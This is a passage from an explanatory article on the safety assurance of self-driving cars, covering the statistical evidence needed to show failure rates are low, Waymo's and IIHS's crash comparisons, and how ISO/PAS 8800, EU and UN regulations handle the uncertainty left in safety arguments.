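Suppose such events occur independently at a constant rate of *λ* per hour. The probability of seeing none in *T* hours is then:

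> *e*^(−*λT*)

To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than the target, the company needs enough hours that a system failing exactly at the target rate would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

> *e*^(−*T* ÷ 10,000,000) = 0.05
>
> *T* = 10,000,000 × ln 20 ≈ 30 million hours

The requirement rises to about 47 million hours if one event occurs and to about 63 million if two occur. A fleet of 4,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would need about two years to complete 30 million hours.

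This estimate assumes that the rate stays the same throughout, and it probably would not. If the company replaces the software halfway, the new version has only 15 million hours. A clean record of that length supports a rate below one in 5 million hours, unless the company can show that the update left the risk unchanged. Driving conditions also vary. If 1% of the driving takes place on rainy nights, 30 million clean hours include only 300,000 such hours, which support a rate below one in 100,000 hours in those conditions.

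Burton and McDermid expect accidents per hour to become a less informative measure as the system and its environment change, and they want separate risk criteria for different scenarios.

A further problem is that the argument itself may be wrong. In slides for a workshop, Strigini (2023) points out that a carefully checked demonstration of safety sometimes turns out to be mistaken. Suppose an argument concludes that a car meets the target exactly, but has a 5% chance of being wrong, and that the true rate in that case is one event in 100,000 hours. The expected rate is:

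> 0.95 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.05 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁷

The expected rate is six times the target, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Improving the car's performance if the argument is right would hardly change the result. If the chance that the argument is wrong were 0.1%, the expected rate would be only about 10% above the target. A stricter target requires more confidence in the argument.

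### What the robotaxi fleets have shown

The best available test of Burton and Herd's 2023 verdict is the record since then of Waymo's driverless cars, which were already carrying passengers when it was published. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles (about 437 million kilometres) up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with those expected from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

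The counts below follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals treat the human figures as exact.

| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

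Waymo raises the injury-crash figure for human drivers because about 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. Even without that adjustment, its cars would have had about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The figure for serious injuries is less certain because it relies on police reports and leaves out crashes for which Waymo has not yet obtained a report. A few more cases would change it noticeably.

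The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares federal reports of automated vehicles' crashes with state records of human drivers' crashes. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged which of the rest a person would probably have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. With 64 crashes, the 95% interval for that reduction is about 60% to 76%.

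The size of the advantage over human drivers depends on which crashes researchers count. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer reportable crashes, while Waymo later reported 90% fewer injury crashes. Minor collisions may explain much of the difference, although the figures also cover different periods. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

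The two analyses are also not independent evidence, because both rely on crash reports that Waymo files with the federal regulator and on mileage that it publishes voluntarily. Waymo also quotes IIHS's chief research officer on its safety page under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners". IIHS did apply its own rules for which crashes to count, so its study is a stronger check on Waymo's method than on Waymo's data.

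### What the miles reveal at levels 3 and 4

At level 2, the evidence is very strong. Chance cannot explain 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,000.

Level 3 concerns which conditions the record covers. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, so the comparison provides no evidence that its cars are safe there. In 2026, they repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes. None of the five areas has much snow. Waymo also cannot adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) say the cars drive on urban roads mapped in advance.

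The comparison group also matters, because the human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo would like to compare its crash rate with that of sober drivers, but nobody knows how many miles sober drivers travel. The record therefore shows that the cars are safer than the current mix of drivers, but not how they compare with careful ones.

There is some evidence that the results carry over to new places. Waymo began driving in Austin and Atlanta later than in its first cities, and it reports 84% and 87% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have had. A company whose process has worked in several cities has better grounds for expecting it to work in the next one, provided that the new city is not very different. Results from two warm southern cities are weak evidence of how safely the cars would drive in a Minneapolis winter.

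At level 4, the record helps less because crash rates leave out incidents in which a car passes a stopped school bus or enters a closed lane without hitting anyone. They also do not show how the fleet would behave in a situation that affects every car at once, as the San Francisco power cut did. The school-bus and power-cut problems emerged after years of public driverless service, so a long record of few crashes did not mean Waymo had identified every important way its cars could go wrong.

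The record is also too short to show that the hourly target is met. At an assumed average speed of 20 miles an hour, 271.3 million miles take about 13.6 million hours, less than half of the 30 million needed even with no hazardous events. If a "hazardous event" means any crash with a serious injury, whoever caused it, the three crashes give a rate of about 2.2 in 10 million hours. The 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 6.5, so the true rate could meet the target or miss it by a wide margin. On the same assumptions, human drivers would have about 43 such crashes in 10 million hours.

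Burton and Herd's verdict therefore needs qualifying. It concerns the argument that risk is acceptable, and a good record afterwards does not prove that Waymo had a convincing argument when it started. But anyone who accepts "much safer than the average driver" as the criterion can now argue fairly convincingly for continuing the service on the same streets, even without understanding the networks in detail. Burton and Herd partly allow for this, since they expect accident rates in service to provide indirect evidence and to let operators lift restrictions gradually. Their verdict is more defensible for a new kind of road, a major software change or an absolute target as strict as one event in 10 million hours.

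Waymo uses its safety framework and safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough before deploying it. It uses crash statistics only afterwards, to check that process.

### Technical, management and governance layers

A decision to deploy also depends on who will notice if it was wrong. Burton and McDermid divide the work into three layers:

- *Technical and human factors* covers the design of the system and the people who use or supervise it.
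- *Management and operations* covers the companies that build, run and maintain it, including their suppliers.
- *Regulation and governance* covers laws, standards and the level of risk that society accepts.

Each layer needs its own observations, a way to interpret them and the power to act on them. For example, the software may slow the car when an unfamiliar input appears. If such inputs become more common, the company may restrict the operational design domain, and a regulator may change the rules.

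The layers can fail together. Burton and McDermid call a failure *systemic* when it arises from interactions between parts of a system or with its surroundings, and they extend the term to management and regulation. Uber's test programme in Tempe is a clear case, because the software relied on a supervisor and the company rarely checked whether the supervisor was watching.

More supervision does not always help. Burton and McDermid warn that a person and an automatic safety monitor may take conflicting actions if both can intervene. They would limit how far the system adapts itself where close human supervision is realistic, but the system may need to adapt more where it is not, as in a driverless taxi. Designers can prepare a monitor only for dangers they can describe, and they could have built the main system to handle those dangers. A monitor is therefore most useful when it relies on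 different information or a different model from the main system.

One suggestion is that regulators track how often human operators intervene, how many technical updates a fleet needs and how often its safety case has to change. These figures might give early warning of a rise in accidents. They are ambiguous, though, because a company that updates its safety case often may have an unsafe product or a conscientious safety team.

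The US reporting system falls short of this. Companies must report crashes to the federal regulator, but not the miles they drive or whether a human was supervising. IIHS could therefore calculate a crash rate for Waymo but not for Cruise, Zoox or any other operator. It concluded that the system is not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

### What the rules ask for

ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's specification for AI safety, applies to both the tyre component and an urban pedestrian detector. Nolte and colleagues explain that it defines an AI model as one that makes inferences or predictions without being completely defined by human knowledge. This includes anything learned from data and excludes programs that only follow predefined rules. The specification sets out processes for development and for monitoring performance throughout the system's life. It does not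 fully cover systems that keep learning on the road, to which other requirements can apply.

The EU and the United Nations regulate the whole vehicle. EU Regulation 2022/1426, published in August 2022, covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. By then, the UN's vehicle regulation body had adopted a regulation on automated lane keeping and was drafting general requirements for automated driving systems. The table describes these texts as of January 2023, when Burton and McDermid reviewed them, so it omits later amendments and the final version of the UN's general requirements.

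| Document | What it asks for | Closest it comes to grading uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety processes for AI components, traceable to the vehicle's requirements, and monitoring in service | Monitoring of performance |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Tests in a fixed set of scenarios, an assessment of the safety concept, and reporting in service | An assessment of how credible the simulation tools are |
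| UN lane-keeping regulation and draft general requirements | Safe driving within the operational design domain, recognition of its limits, compliance with traffic rules, and a fallback after failures | None described |

None of these accounts mentions a duty to grade the uncertainty remaining in the whole safety argument. The EU's credibility assessment comes closest, because it covers how far one kind of evidence can be trusted, much as an assurance claim point does. It does not cover the list of scenarios, where a level 4 doubt would be more damaging.

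The EU's AI Act does not fill this gap directly. Burton and McDermid explain that automated driving would count as high-risk under the Act, but that the car industry's existing approval rules take precedence. Lawmakers are supposed to take the Act's requirements into account when they revise those rules.

A 2022 proposal from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government advisory body, goes further towards a full safety argument. Manufacturers would define a "safe and ethical operating concept" for their vehicles and submit a safety case for approval. The concept would cover, for example, obeying road rules, avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, and entering and leaving the operational design domain. A separate regulator would then monitor accident figures once the vehicles were in service. Manufacturers would not have to prove a very low accident rate in advance,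 but road users would bear part of the risk while the evidence accumulated.

Burton and McDermid see three options for a regulator when no standard quite fits a new system. It can restrict the system until existing standards cover it, accept other measures that the manufacturer shows to be equivalent, or prohibit it. The tyre component is a good candidate for the first option because it is part of a chassis control system that carmakers already know how to approve. Robotaxis mostly need the second, which puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. Burton and McDermid accept that this leaves some assurance uncertainty, and want regulators to compensate through deployment conditions and continued monitoring.

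To decide consistently whether a function can be deployed, a regulator would need to know how much uncertainty there is and where it lies. Burton and McDermid recommend defining the statistical confidence that the evidence must reach and including it in the risk targets. That would cover level 2. For levels 3 and 4, they propose assessing systematic task complexity as a condition of approval, but the criteria for this assessment remain a research question.
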